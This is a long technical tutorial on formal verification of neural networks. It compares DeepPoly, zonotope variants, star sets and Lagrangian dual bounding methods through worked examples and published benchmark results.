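DeepPoly is precise because it substitutes all the way back to the inputs. If it stopped after step 1 and used the ranges of z1 and z2, it would get 0.5 - 1 - 1 = -1.5, which is the interval bound. In a deeper network, it repeats steps 1 and 2 for each layer. The lines depend on l and u, so DeepPoly first has to run a back-substitution for every neuron in the earlier hidden layers.

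### Why neither DeepPoly nor DeepZ is always tighter

DeepZ also gives -0.5 on the running network, because the result depends only on the upper lines, which are the same in DeepZ and DeepPoly. The lower line here is a = 0.5z in DeepZ, while in DeepPoly its slope is 0 or 1.

In the earlier example, DeepZ cannot prove that a1 + a2 + 0.5 is positive. DeepPoly proves it by using a = 0 as the lower line, which gives a1 + a2 ≥ 0.

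Suppose the output also depended directly on x1, and the property were that a1 + a2 - x1 + 0.5 is positive. In DeepZ, a1 + a2 - x1 = 1 + 0.5ε3 + 0.5ε4, which is never below 0, so the proof succeeds. DeepPoly's lower bound on a1 + a2 - x1 is -x1 if it uses a = 0 for both neurons, x1 if it uses a = z for both, and x2 or -x2 if it mixes them. Each bound can be as low as -1, so the proof fails for every choice. Optimised variants of CROWN avoid part of this problem by adjusting the slope to the property.

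SRI Lab compared the two domains on large convolutional networks trained with DiffAI. The results are several years old, but they show the same pattern:

| Dataset | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 97%, 5 s | 97%, 50 s |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 79%, 7 s | 78%, 61 s |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 37%, 17 s | 43%, 88 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.006 | 50%, 39 s | 52%, 322 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 33%, 46 s | 40%, 331 s |

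DeepPoly usually proved at least as much, and its advantage grew with the perturbation, but it took five to ten times as long.

### How time and memory grow

The worst case does not explain the difference in speed, because for both domains the total time grows roughly with the square of the depth and the cube of the width, plus a term proportional to the number of inputs. In the earlier MNIST example, with 784 inputs and six layers of 500 unstable neurons, the zonotope method must multiply 3,285 vectors (the centre and generators) by the sixth layer's weights. DeepPoly stores only a few numbers per neuron besides the weights, but to bound the sixth layer it must multiply that layer's weight matrix by the matrices of all five earlier layers, once for the lower bounds and once for the upper bounds. This takes as much arithmetic as passing 5,568 vectors through a layer of 500 neurons.

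Stable neurons add no generators to a zonotope, whereas DeepPoly still multiplies the full matrices unless its implementation skips the zeros. This probably explains some of DeepZ's advantage in the table, since training with DiffAI tends to produce stable neurons.

The number of quantities to bound matters even more to the choice of domain. If a verifier already has intermediate bounds and needs only one output, back-substitution carries a single row of coefficients through the network, which takes about as much computation as one evaluation. A zonotope still needs a generator for every input that can vary. If every pixel of a 224 by 224 colour image can vary, that means 150,528 generators before the first ReLU.

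### Star sets

A star set replaces the box of noise symbols with a general polytope:

{c + Vα : Cα ≤ d}.

The columns of V act as the generators, and the inequalities Cα ≤ d limit the coefficients α. An affine layer changes only c and V, so it causes no loss of precision. The closely related constrained zonotopes keep the noise symbols in [-1, 1] and add linear constraints on them.

The extra inequalities make it possible to cut a star at z = 0 exactly, which AI2 could not do with zonotopes. Half of a star is simply a star with one more inequality. A verifier can therefore split at each unstable ReLU, keep the neuron unchanged in one half and set it to zero in the other. The running network gives four stars:

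- where z1 and z2 are both at least 0, a1 + a2 = 2·x1, which is at most 2;
- where only z1 is positive, a1 + a2 = x1 + x2, which is at most 2;
- where only z2 is positive, a1 + a2 = x1 - x2, which is at most 2;
- where neither is positive, a1 + a2 = 0.

So f is at least 0.5, which is its true minimum, and the property holds. However, n unstable neurons can produce 2^n stars.

A verifier can avoid splitting by adding one new coefficient per unstable neuron, along with the three inequalities of the triangle relaxation. This produces a single star, and the bound on the running network falls back to -0.5. Computing each range then requires two linear programs, whereas with a zonotope it requires only a sum of absolute values.

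### What polynomial terms add

A polynomial zonotope can also store curved relations. Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) use a matrix version of the domain. For vectors, it is the set of all points

c + Σᵢ (Πₖ αₖ^E(k,i))·gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼ·hⱼ, with every αₖ and βⱼ in [-1, 1].

The vectors gᵢ and hⱼ are generators. The symbols αₖ can be raised to powers and multiplied together, with whole-number exponents given by the matrix E. Each βⱼ appears only once, usually to represent an approximation error. If every gᵢ is multiplied by a single αₖ to the first power, the set is an ordinary zonotope.

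Consider one ReLU whose pre-activation is z = 2α, so that it ranges over [-2, 2]. DeepZ gives

a = α + 0.5 + 0.5·ε_new.

For a better approximation, write ReLU(2α) as α + |α|. The difference |α| - α² always lies between 0 and 0.25, so

a = α + α² + 0.125 + 0.125·β.

The error term is now a quarter as large. In the plane of z and a, the enclosure is a curved band that follows the bend of the ReLU. Its area is 1, half that of the triangle, which is possible because the band isn't convex.

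Using this approximation for both neurons of the running network gives

a1 + a2 = x1 + (x1² + x2²)/2 + 0.25 + 0.125·β1 + 0.125·β2.

The products x1·x2 cancel. The right-hand side is at most 2.5, so f ≥ 0. This improves on the lower bound of -0.5 from the triangles but still does not prove that f is strictly positive.

Polynomial terms can quickly become too numerous. Squaring an expression with 784 noise symbols can produce 307,720 squares and products. Finding the exact range of a polynomial over a box is also hard in general, so tools limit the number of terms and enclose the rest.

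The domain is most natural where the computation contains products. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues verify analog neural networks, circuits in which manufacturing variations change the weights. Each layer therefore multiplies an uncertain matrix by an uncertain vector, and the product of two polynomials is a polynomial. Their method took between 1 and 10 seconds per input, compared with 14 minutes to 23 hours for circuit simulations. One convolutional MNIST network classified 93% of the test inputs correctly without variations. The method proved that 81% are classified correctly under variations within one standard deviation, but only 28% under variations within three. The proofs apply to a fitted model of the circuit. This model's sets contained about 98% to 99.5% of the simulated outputs, so the proofs do not cover every possible chip.

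### Multi-norm zonotopes for transformers

Ordinary noise symbols vary independently, which suits a perturbation that may change every input by up to ε. Other perturbations limit the combined change across inputs. For example, an l2 perturbation limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the allowed changes form a ball. A zonotope that encloses this ball in a box also includes corners that no allowed perturbation reaches.

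Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, introduced the multi-norm zonotope for this purpose. It has two groups of noise symbols:

{c + Aφ + Bε : ‖φ‖ₚ ≤ 1, every entry of ε in [-1, 1]}.

The vector φ describes the perturbation, and ε holds the errors from later approximations. If a neuron has coefficients (3, 4) for two l2 symbols, the symbols can change its value by at most √(3² + 4²) = 5, compared with 7 if they were independent.

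Transformers also need a rule for products, because their attention layers compute dot products between vectors that depend on the same input. Multiplying two neurons of a zonotope gives a constant, linear terms and products of noise symbols. The verifier keeps the constant and linear terms and uses a new noise symbol to enclose the range of the products. For x = ε1, the square x·x lies in [0, 1], so it becomes 0.5 + 0.5·ε_new, while interval arithmetic would give [-1, 1].

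In 2021, Bonaert and colleagues reported average certified radii 28 times larger than those of the best earlier method. They also certified long word sequences against an attacker who could replace each word with a synonym. Checking every combination of synonyms would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. Both results were for small transformers and did not make large language models verifiable.

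### Comparing two runs or two networks

Back-substitution requires the verifier to choose in advance which quantity to bound. Forward propagation produces a set that a program can use in further computations, and several recent applications rely on this.

Athavale and colleagues use differential zonotopes, a domain that Teuber and colleagues developed to compare two networks. It consists of a zonotope for each run and a third one for the difference between them, all with shared noise symbols. If the two runs apply W1x + b1 and W2y + b2, the difference becomes

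W1(x - y) + (W1 - W2)y + (b1 - b2).

When both runs use the same network, only W1(x - y) remains.

Suppose two inputs in the running network's square differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate. Two separate DeepZ runs each put a1 + a2 in [-1, 3], so they only show that the two outputs differ by at most 4. Tracking the differences through the network gives a tighter bound. The two values of z1 differ by some d1 and the two values of z2 by some d2, both in [-0.2, 0.2]. A ReLU never reverses or enlarges a difference, so the difference in a1 lies between 0 and d1, and we can enclose it in 0.5·d1 + 0.1·ε_new. The same rule applies to a2. Since d1 + d2 is twice the difference in x1, the terms 0.5·d1 and 0.5·d2 add up to at most 0.1. The two new error terms add at most 0.1 each, so the difference in a1 + a2 is at most 0.3, compared with a true maximum of 0.2.

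Athavale and colleagues use this to prove global robustness, which covers all pairs of nearby inputs instead of one chosen input. Their version requires the network to give two nearby inputs the same class if it classifies both with high confidence. They report that the previous method handled networks with up to 15 ReLUs. Their tool, TwoSafe, handles networks up to 500 ReLUs wide, networks with six layers of 50 ReLUs, and networks with up to 561 inputs.

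Engineers often quantize a network, rounding its weights and activations to a few bits so that it runs on small devices, and want to know how much this can change the output. In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) propagate one zonotope through the original network and another through the quantized one, then bound the difference. Rounding moves a value by at most 0.5, so one noise symbol can cover the error. Quantization also clamps each value to the available range, and their transformer covers both operations with a single symbol, which halves the number of new generators.

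On the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, plain zonotopes were about 300 times faster on average than the symbolic method of QEBVerif, an earlier tool that tracks linear relations. Zonotopes with added constraints gave error bounds 70% to 85% narrower than the symbolic method's at the two smallest input radii, and still took less time. At larger radii, the symbolic method gave tighter bounds.

### Feedback controllers

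A neural network controller reads the state of a physical system and chooses an action, which changes the state it reads next. A verifier has to repeat this loop for every control step. Each time, it puts the network's output set into the equations of motion and uses the resulting set of states as the next input set. A lower bound on one output would therefore not be enough to continue.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four tools on twelve such problems, on the same hardware. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for the network, JuliaReach uses ordinary zonotopes, and CROWN-Reach uses linear bounds. The fourth tool, immrax, uses a slightly different control loop. A selection of the results for the first three shows how much the best choice varies:

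| Problem | CORA | JuliaReach | CROWN-Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with rotating weight, sigmoid controller | 4.7 s | 0.1 s | 7.1 s |
| Cart with rotating weight, ReLU controller | 9.0 s | 66 s | 2.9 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | unknown | 825 s | 67 s |
| Quadrotor | 33 s | unknown | 3,466 s |
| Navigation, standard controller | 412 s | not verified | 135 s |
| Navigation, set-trained controller | 2.3 s | 7.6 s | 22 s |

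CORA settled 21 of the 23 instances in its results, although it proved one only for a smaller set of starting states. Much of the other tools' running time comes from splitting. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's starting states into 1,024 pieces, and JuliaReach used 240 boxes for the cart's ReLU controller. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the domain, because the tools also model the physical system differently. The networks were also small, with at most a thousand neurons.

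A controller can also use zonotopes while it runs. *From Points to Sets* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) simulates a quadrotor carrying a hanging load through a gate. A network compresses the 16 numbers that describe the system's state into 8, and safety functions of those 8 numbers determine when the controller must intervene. Because sensors are imprecise, the controller evaluates these functions over a zonotope of possible states. The quadrotor passed safely in all five trials, compared with one of five when the controller used only the estimated state and two of five with a fixed safety margin. Five trials are few, and they do not prove that the controller is safe. The formal guarantee does not yet apply to the simulated quadrotor because the compressed model's prediction errors are too large.

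### Parts of a language model

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) apply CORA to language models, mainly GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters in 12 blocks. Interpretability researchers often study a language model through replacement networks, which imitate one part of the model using neurons that are easier to interpret. Ladner and Althoff bound how far such a replacement can differ from the original when someone rephrases the input, but they do not verify what the model writes.

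The replacement's hidden layer has 24,576 neurons, while the model's internal state has 768 entries per token. Storing an ordinary zonotope after that layer could take about 623 million numbers. But the replacement has only one nonlinear layer and the input set is a box, so interval arithmetic gives the exact pre-activation ranges. CORA can then choose the slopes and multiply together the matrices on either side of the layer without building the large zonotope. This reduces time and memory by a factor of about 32.

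Verification took a median of 1.4 minutes per sentence and block on a laptop. Ladner and Althoff built the input set for each block from activations they recorded on rephrased sentences, because a set propagated from the first block often becomes too large to be useful. The separate proofs can be joined only if each block's output set fits inside the next block's input set, and at layer 6 the input sets are still about five times too small. So even for a model from 2019, CORA can verify only individual parts so far.

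### How training changes the choice

Certified training computes a bound over a whole input set and adjusts the weights to improve it, whereas ordinary training lowers the error at individual inputs. This can make even a crude domain sufficient. Suppose training multiplied all the first-layer weights of the network in the running example by 0.6. Interval arithmetic would then give f ≥ 2.5 - 1.2 - 1.2 = 0.1, and the proof would succeed without zonotopes. However, the outputs would also vary less, which may reduce accuracy on a real task.

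Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, take this idea to its conclusion. A barrier certificate is a function that separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. Among other conditions, it must be positive on every unsafe state. If a zonotope gives the lower bound L on its values there, the training loss for this condition is

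max(0, η - L),

where η is a small positive number. A loss of zero means that L is at least η, which proves the condition. Similar terms cover the other conditions, so training that reaches a total loss of zero also completes the proof.

The navigation results above show how much training can shorten verification. Both controllers have two hidden layers of 64 neurons, but the second was trained on sets of states instead of single states. CORA took 412 seconds on the first controller and 2.3 seconds on the second, and JuliaReach could verify only the second. Ladner and Althoff found a similar effect in GPT-2, where set-based training reduced the proven bound on a replacement's error by about 90%. However, only two or three of its 20 most active features provably stayed in the top 20 when the input changed.

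Even when training has made a network verifiable, the fastest domain may be too imprecise to verify it on most inputs. SRI Lab reports that PRIMA, a more precise method that bounds groups of neurons together, proved the DiffAI-trained MNIST network robust at ε = 0.3 on 775 of the first 1,000 test images. Attacks showed that it could be robust on at most 804. DeepZ proved robustness on only 37% of a smaller set of images.

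Networks trained with plain intervals often end up with more provable robustness than networks trained with tighter relaxations. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović et al., 2022) traces this partly to how smoothly the bounds respond to changes in the weights. For example, DeepPoly's lower line for a ReLU with l = -2 switches from a = 0 to a = z as u passes 2, so the lower bound drops suddenly from 0 to -2, while the interval bound stays at 0. Training changes the weights in small steps, and jumps like this can lead those steps in the wrong direction. It can therefore make sense to train with a simple domain and verify with a more precise one.

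| Situation | Domain to try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained with interval or zonotope bounds | Intervals, then zonotopes | Simple bounds may already be tight enough |
| One output of a large network with many inputs | DeepPoly or CROWN | Back-substitution carries one row of coefficients |
| Few inputs, and a need for the whole output set | Zonotopes | One forward pass gives a set for further computation |
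| Two runs or two versions of a network | Differential zonotopes | They bound the difference directly |
| Controller in a loop with curved dynamics | Polynomial zonotopes, or zonotopes with splitting | Errors accumulate at every control step |
| Uncertain weights | Polynomial zonotopes | They can represent products of uncertain quantities |
| Transformer with l1 or l2 perturbations | Multi-norm zonotopes | They respect the shared perturbation budget |
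| Small network that needs an exact answer | Star sets with splitting | They can cut at each ReLU without loss |

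## Computing a bound from a Lagrangian dual

The domains described so far all enclose the values that a layer can produce. A Lagrangian method instead allows parts of the network to use different values for a variable they share, and adds the difference, times a multiplier, to the objective. A network needs one or two multipliers for every hidden neuron, whereas the expression x - x needed only one.

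### Relaxing the equations of the network

Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, write the network as a list of equations and move these into the objective. Let W be the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, -1). The running example then becomes

minimise 2.5 - a1 - a2, subject to z = Wx and a = ReLU(z).

Give the equation z = Wx the multipliers ρ and the equation a = ReLU(z) the multipliers τ, one per neuron in each case. The penalised objective is

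2.5 - a1 - a2 + ρ·(Wx - z) + τ·(a - ReLU(z)).

(Dvijotham and colleagues maximise the violation of the property and bound it from above, which is the same computation with the signs reversed.) We minimise this expression over x in the input box, each z in [-2, 2] and each a in [0, 2], and no longer require the equations to hold. No term now mixes x, z and a, so the minimum is 2.5 plus the minima of three kinds of small problem:

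- over x, minimise ρ·Wx;
- over each neuron's z, minimise -ρz - τ·ReLU(z);
- over each neuron's a, minimise (τ - 1)a.

With all multipliers at zero, each activation contributes -2 and everything else vanishes. The result is -1.5, the interval bound.

By weak duality, every choice of ρ and τ gives a valid bound. The dual function is also concave, so a search for better multipliers cannot get stuck at a suboptimal local maximum. The method is quite general, since it needs only an activation function that we can handle on an interval and an input set over which linear functions are easy to minimise. For instance, an attacker might be able to change at most k pixels, each by up to ε. To minimise a linear function over this set, we change only the k pixels with the largest coefficients in absolute value.

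A poor choice of the multipliers τ can loosen the bound. In the running network with ρ fixed at (-0.5, -0.5), the bound is -0.5 for τ = (1, 1), -2.5 for τ = (0.5, 0.5), and -4.5 for τ = (0, 0). Dvijotham and colleagues avoid this problem for the last hidden layer by putting its ReLU directly into the objective, which amounts to setting τ = (1, 1) here. But in a deeper network, every earlier hidden layer has a free τ, and the search has to find good values for all of them.

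### Copying the pre-activations

Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, remove τ altogether. They give each pre-activation vector two copies. The copy zA is the output of the affine layer, and the copy zB is the input of the ReLU. For the running network this gives

minimise 2.5 - ReLU(zB1) - ReLU(zB2), subject to zA = Wx and zA = zB.

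Only the constraint zA = zB moves into the objective, as the penalty ρ·(zA - zB). The dual function is therefore

g(ρ) = 2.5 + min over x of ρ·Wx + min over zB of (-ReLU(zB1) - ReLU(zB2) - ρ·zB).

This is the sign convention of Jordan and colleagues. Bunel and colleagues penalise zB - zA, so their multipliers have the opposite sign.

A deeper network splits in the same way. Suppose it has n hidden layers, and let (k) after a symbol denote the layer. W(k) and b(k) are the weights and biases that produce the pre-activations of layer k, and W(n+1) and b(n+1) produce the output. Then g(ρ) is the sum of

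- the minimum over x of ρ(1)·(W(1)x + b(1));
- for each k from 1 to n - 1, the minimum over zB(k) of ρ(k+1)·(W(k+1)ReLU(zB(k)) + b(k+1)) - ρ(k)·zB(k);
- the minimum over zB(n) of W(n+1)ReLU(zB(n)) + b(n+1) - ρ(n)·zB(n).

Each hidden layer's problem contains one ReLU layer and the affine layer after it. The multipliers ρ(k) appear only in the two problems that share the pre-activations of layer k.

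De Palma and colleagues compare the decomposition with the dual of Dvijotham and colleagues. For ReLU networks, g(ρ) is at least as high as the other dual function at the same ρ, for any τ. The two are equal when τ is determined by ρ and the next layer's weights, as τ = (1, 1) is in the running network. The decomposition therefore searches a smaller space that still contains the best multipliers.

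### Why the hidden layers need bounds

The input box appears only in the problem over x. Unless we restrict zB as well, the other problems can choose absurdly large pre-activations.

Evaluating the dual function for the running network requires minimising -ReLU(z) - ρz over z for each neuron. This expression is bounded below as z → ∞ only if ρ ≤ -1, and as z → -∞ only if ρ ≥ 0. No ρ satisfies both conditions, so without bounds on z the dual function is minus infinity for every choice of multipliers.

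The remedy is to keep zB(k) within the intermediate bounds of layer k. This excludes no values that the network can actually compute, so the dual function remains a lower bound. A set that is too small would lose this guarantee. For example, if a verifier wrongly used [-0.5, 0.5] for both neurons, the dual function at ρ = (0, 0) would be 1.5, which is above the true minimum of 0.5.

The same dual method could compute the intermediate bounds, but Salman and colleagues point out that a practical network may require solving millions of these optimization problems. Bunel and colleagues therefore bound the hidden layers with propagation methods that need little computation.

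### Solving one neuron at a time

If the intermediate bounds are boxes, each layer's problem splits further into one problem per neuron:

minimise w·ReLU(z) - ρz over z in [l, u].

Here w is the coefficient of the neuron's activation. In the last hidden layer it is the output weight, and in layer k it is the neuron's entry in the product of ρ(k+1) and W(k+1).

The function is linear on either side of zero, so its minimum over an unstable neuron's range lies at l, 0 or u. The three values to compare are

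-ρl, 0 and (w - ρ)u.

For a stable neuron, the function is linear over the whole range, so its minimum is at one of the two ends. For a sigmoid, the minimum can also lie where w·σ′(z) = ρ. Since σ′ = σ(1 - σ), this is a quadratic equation in σ.

The problem over x is just as simple. For a box, each input takes its lower or upper limit, depending on the sign of its coefficient. For an l2 ball of radius ε around x0, the minimum of ρ·Wx is ρ·Wx0 - ε‖Wᵀρ‖₂. Bunel et al. and De Palma et al. both omit the weight matrix from the formula for the minimising input. An implementation that used their formula could miss the minimum and report a bound that is too high.

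In the running network, w = -1, l = -2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so each contributes the smallest of 2ρ, 0 and -2 - 2ρ. The problem over x contributes -2 times the larger of |ρ1| and |ρ2|. Some values are:

| ρ | Problem over x | Each neuron | Bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | -2 | -1.5 |
| (-0.25, -0.25) | -0.5 | -1.5 | -1 |
| (-0.5, -0.5) | -1 | -1 | -0.5 |
| (-1, -1) | -2 | -2 | -3.5 |

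At ρ = (0, 0), the copies can disagree without penalty, so we get the interval bound. De Palma and colleagues note that, in general, setting all multipliers to zero reproduces interval arithmetic. The highest value that any multipliers can reach here is -0.5, at ρ = (-0.5, -0.5).

### Dual ascent

The table suggests moving ρ in the direction that raises the bound. The dual function has kinks, so it does not have a gradient everywhere, but it always has a supergradient. Let zA* and zB* be the copies that attain the minimum at the current ρ. The vector

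zA* - zB*

is then a supergradient. To see why, change the multipliers to ρ′ and keep the same copies. Their penalised objective becomes g(ρ) + (zA* - zB*)·(ρ′ - ρ), and the new minimum cannot be higher than this. So if some ρ′ gives a better bound, the move from ρ to ρ′ must have a positive product with zA* - zB*. A short enough step along the supergradient therefore always brings ρ closer to the best multipliers.

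The algorithm is as follows:

1. Compute a range [l, u] for every hidden neuron with a cheap method.
2. Choose starting values for ρ, for example all zeros.
3. Minimise over x and compute zA(1)* = W(1)x + b(1).
4. For each hidden layer k, compute the coefficients w, test l, 0 and u for each unstable neuron and the two ends for each stable one, and record the minimisers as zB(k)*. If k is less than n, also compute zA(k+1)* = W(k+1)ReLU(zB(k)*) + b(k+1).
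5. Add up all the minima and constants. The sum is a valid lower bound, so keep it if it is the highest so far. If it is positive, the proof is complete.
6. Add a step size times zA(k)* - zB(k)* to ρ(k) for every k, and return to step 3.

Multiplying ρ by the weights uses the same operations as backpropagating gradients, and computing zA is the same as running a layer forwards. Each round therefore takes about one backward and one forward pass, and a GPU can process hundreds of bounding problems at once.

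In the running network at ρ = (0, 0), z = 2 is optimal for both neurons, and every x is equally good. Suppose the program returns x = (0, 0). The supergradient zA* - zB* is then (0, 0) - (2, 2) = (-2, -2). A step size of 0.25 leads to (-0.5, -0.5) and the best bound, but a step size of 0.5 leads to (-1, -1) and a bound of -3.5. If the program returns x = (1, 1) instead, zA* is (2, 0) and the supergradient is (0, -2). A step size of 0.25 leads to (0, -0.5), where the bound is still -1.5.

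A step may therefore leave the bound unchanged or lower it, so step 5 keeps the highest value. The usual precaution is to shorten the steps over time. Bunel and colleagues use Adam, a standard optimiser for training neural networks, and reduce the step size linearly from 0.01 to 0.0001 when they bound the output on its own.

Dual ascent can stop after any round and still give a valid lower bound, because each round minimises the penalised objective exactly. Many linear programming solvers approach the minimum from above, so their intermediate values are not lower bounds. The dual simplex method does produce valid intermediate bounds, but Bunel and colleagues find its steps too slow for stopping early to save much time.

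### The proximal method

Supergradient steps depend heavily on the step size. Bunel and colleagues also give a proximal method, which adds a quadratic penalty to the objective:

ρ·(zA - zB) + ‖zA - zB‖²/(2η).

After minimising the penalised objective, the method adds (zA - zB)/η to ρ. A larger η weakens the quadratic penalty and makes the changes to ρ smaller.

In the running network, suppose we start at ρ = (0, 0) with any η up to 2 and solve this problem exactly, using the triangle relaxation in place of each ReLU. At the minimum, zA = (1, 1) and both entries of zB equal 1 + η/2. Each entry of zA - zB is then -η/2, and dividing by η gives -0.5, so one update reaches the best multipliers, (-0.5, -0.5).

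However, the quadratic term links the two copies again, so the problem no longer splits into separate layers. Bunel and colleagues solve it approximately with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which replaces the objective with a linear approximation, finds the point that minimises it, and moves part of the way towards that point. The linear problem has the same form as in dual ascent, so it can be solved by testing l, 0 and u. Since the true objective is quadratic along the line between the two points, a formula gives the best distance to move.

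The triangle relaxation is essential here because Frank-Wolfe averages points, and the average of two points on the graph of a ReLU usually lies off the graph but always inside the triangle.

The method can also stop at any time, but the verifier must then drop the quadratic term and compute g(ρ) exactly at the final multipliers. The value of an approximately solved quadratic problem is not a lower bound.

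### One backward pass as a point of the dual

Back-substitution, as in DeepPoly and CROWN, also evaluates this dual function. For ReLU networks, De Palma and colleagues find the corresponding multipliers as follows:

1. In the last hidden layer, let w be the vector of output weights.
2. For each neuron, multiply w by the slope of the line that would replace its ReLU: the lower line if w is positive and the upper line if w is negative. The result is ρ for that neuron.
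3. Multiply ρ by the weights of the layer to get w for the layer before, and return to step 2 until the inputs are reached.

We can check this by substituting these multipliers into the problem for one unstable neuron. As in DeepZ, let λ be the slope of the upper line and 2μ its height at z = 0. If w is negative, then ρ = λw and the problem is to minimise w(ReLU(z) - λz). Since ReLU(z) - λz is at most 2μ, the minimum is 2μw, which is the constant that back-substitution adds when it uses the upper line. If w is positive and the lower line is a = sz, with s between 0 and 1, the problem is to minimise w(ReLU(z) - sz). The minimum is 0, and back-substitution with the lower line also adds no constant. For a stable neuron, the objective is zero over the whole range. Adding the biases and the minimum of the problem over x to these minima gives exactly the back-substitution bound.

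In the running example, both output weights are -1 and both upper lines have slope 0.5, so ρ = (-0.5, -0.5). These are the coefficients of z1 and z2 in the inequality f ≥ 0.5 - 0.5·z1 - 0.5·z2 from DeepPoly's calculation. A single backward pass finds the best multipliers for this network.

The dual can give a tighter bound than DeepPoly. DeepPoly could not prove that a1 + a2 - x1 + 0.5 is positive, because every combination of its lower lines gives a bound of -0.5. In the dual, these four combinations are the points where ρ1 and ρ2 are each 0 or 1, and the term -x1 belongs to the problem over x. With ρ = (0.5, 0.5), the objective over x becomes -x1 + x1 = 0, and each neuron's problem is to minimise ReLU(z) - 0.5z, whose minimum is 0. Adding the constant gives a bound of 0.5, which is the true minimum, so the property holds. Dual ascent can start at DeepPoly's multipliers and move to (0.5,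 0.5).

### DeepZ and the Wong–Kolter bounds

*Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) encloses all the outputs that a bounded perturbation can produce in a convex set, and trains networks so that the predicted class stays the same throughout that set. Its fast bound also corresponds to one backward pass. For an unstable neuron, the bound uses the upper line of the triangle and a lower line with the same slope, u/(u - l).

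These are the top and bottom sides of DeepZ's parallelogram. Jordan and colleagues state that the smallest box around DeepZ's zonotope in any layer is the box that Wong and Kolter compute. We can prove this layer by layer.

In the first hidden layer, both methods compute the exact range of an affine function over the input box. If their ranges agree in every layer before layer k, both methods use the same λ and μ for every earlier neuron. We can then write a pre-activation t in layer k in terms of the previous layer's activations, replace each activation by its approximation, and repeat this layer by layer back to the inputs.

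Consider an unstable neuron whose activation has coefficient w in this expression.

- DeepZ replaces the activation with λz + μ + μ·ε_new. Apart from the term λwz, this adds wμ + wμ·ε_new, which has a minimum of wμ - |w|μ. That is 0 if w is positive and 2μw if w is negative.
- Wong and Kolter use the lower line λz if w is positive, which adds 0. If w is negative, they use the upper line λz + 2μ, which adds 2μw.

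The constants are the same. The coefficient of z is λw in both methods, whatever the sign of w, so the coefficients stay equal back to the inputs. Both methods end with the same linear function over the same input box, so their lower bounds on t agree. The upper bounds agree too, by the argument applied to -t. The ranges in layer k are thus equal, and the same reasoning applies to the next layer.

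For example, both methods give the bounds [-0.5, 3.5] for f in the running network. Fast-Lin uses the same parallel lines, so the result also explains why DeepZ and Fast-Lin proved the same number of properties in Singh and colleagues' tests.

### Why the best bound equals the linear program

No choice of ρ can raise the bound on the running network above -0.5. The linear program with triangles also gives -0.5, even though the dual function uses the exact ReLU.

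To see why, let x = (1, 0), so that zA = (1, 1). For each neuron, suppose zB is 2 with weight 3/4 and -2 with weight 1/4. The average of zB is then 1, which matches zA, and the average activation is 1.5. The penalty ρ·(zA - zB) therefore averages to zero for every ρ, and the penalised objective averages to 2.5 - 1.5 - 1.5 = -0.5. Since a minimum cannot be higher than an average, g(ρ) is at most -0.5 for every ρ.

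The mixture is also the solution of the linear program, which sets both activations to 1.5 at the same input. In general, the penalty can only force the copies to agree on average, and averages of points on the graph of a ReLU fill the whole triangle.

The three-point test leads to the same conclusion. It compares the points at z = l, 0 and u, which are the corners of the triangle. A linear function takes its minimum over a triangle at a corner, so replacing the ReLU with the triangle does not change g(ρ) for any ρ. So g is also the dual function of the linear program. When a linear program has a finite minimum, the best dual value equals that minimum. De Palma and colleagues prove that both their dual and that of Dvijotham and colleagues reach this value.

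### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues extend this result beyond ReLUs, to sigmoid, tanh, step functions and some forms of max pooling. The best possible bounds are the same whether a verifier replaces every activation function with the smallest convex set around its graph and solves the resulting problem, or applies Lagrangian relaxation to the original network. Faster propagation methods that relax each activation function separately cannot produce tighter bounds. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

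Narrower intermediate bounds can raise this limit, but not in the running network, since z1 and z2 really do reach both -2 and 2. The barrier is at -0.5, the true minimum is 0.5, and better multipliers cannot close the gap. (The earlier proof with triangles succeeded only because Ehlers's method adds the assumption of a counterexample.)

In the large 2019 experiment mentioned earlier, Salman and colleagues measured the gap that the barrier leaves on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, some trained ordinarily and some trained for robustness. They compared the largest perturbation that the optimal relaxation could prove safe with the smallest one that a standard attack could exploit. The attack's perturbation was consistently 1.5 to 5 times larger.

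Some of this gap could come from the attack, which may miss smaller harmful perturbations. But Salman and colleagues also counted how many images each method could prove robust and compared some of the results with an exact solver's. The optimal relaxation still closed little of the gap, so the relaxation itself must cause a good part of it.

The barrier applies only to methods that relax each activation function separately and do not split the problem into cases. Semidefinite relaxations already avoided it in 2019, and a year later *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* showed that a tighter relaxation of single neurons, based on all of a neuron's inputs, can overcome it. Later verifiers have also used extra linear constraints, branch and bound, or zonotopes in place of the boxes, as in ZonoDual.

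### Bound quality and running times in 2020 and 2021

It also matters how quickly a verifier can approach the barrier. In 2020, Bunel and colleagues tested this with perturbations of up to 12/255 on a CIFAR-10 network trained against attacks with ε = 8/255. De Palma and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2021 with CROWN as the starting point. Both papers used Gurobi, a commercial solver, to compute the exact minimum of the linear program.

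With equal running times, supergradient ascent on the decomposition gave consistently tighter bounds than ascent on the dual of Dvijotham and colleagues. The proximal method's bounds were tighter still on average. Stopping Gurobi early made its bounds much worse and saved little time. CROWN was about a thousand times faster than the iterative methods, but its bounds were looser. The dual of Dvijotham and colleagues did particularly badly on a network without robust training, where its bounds for some properties were still loose after 1,040 rounds.

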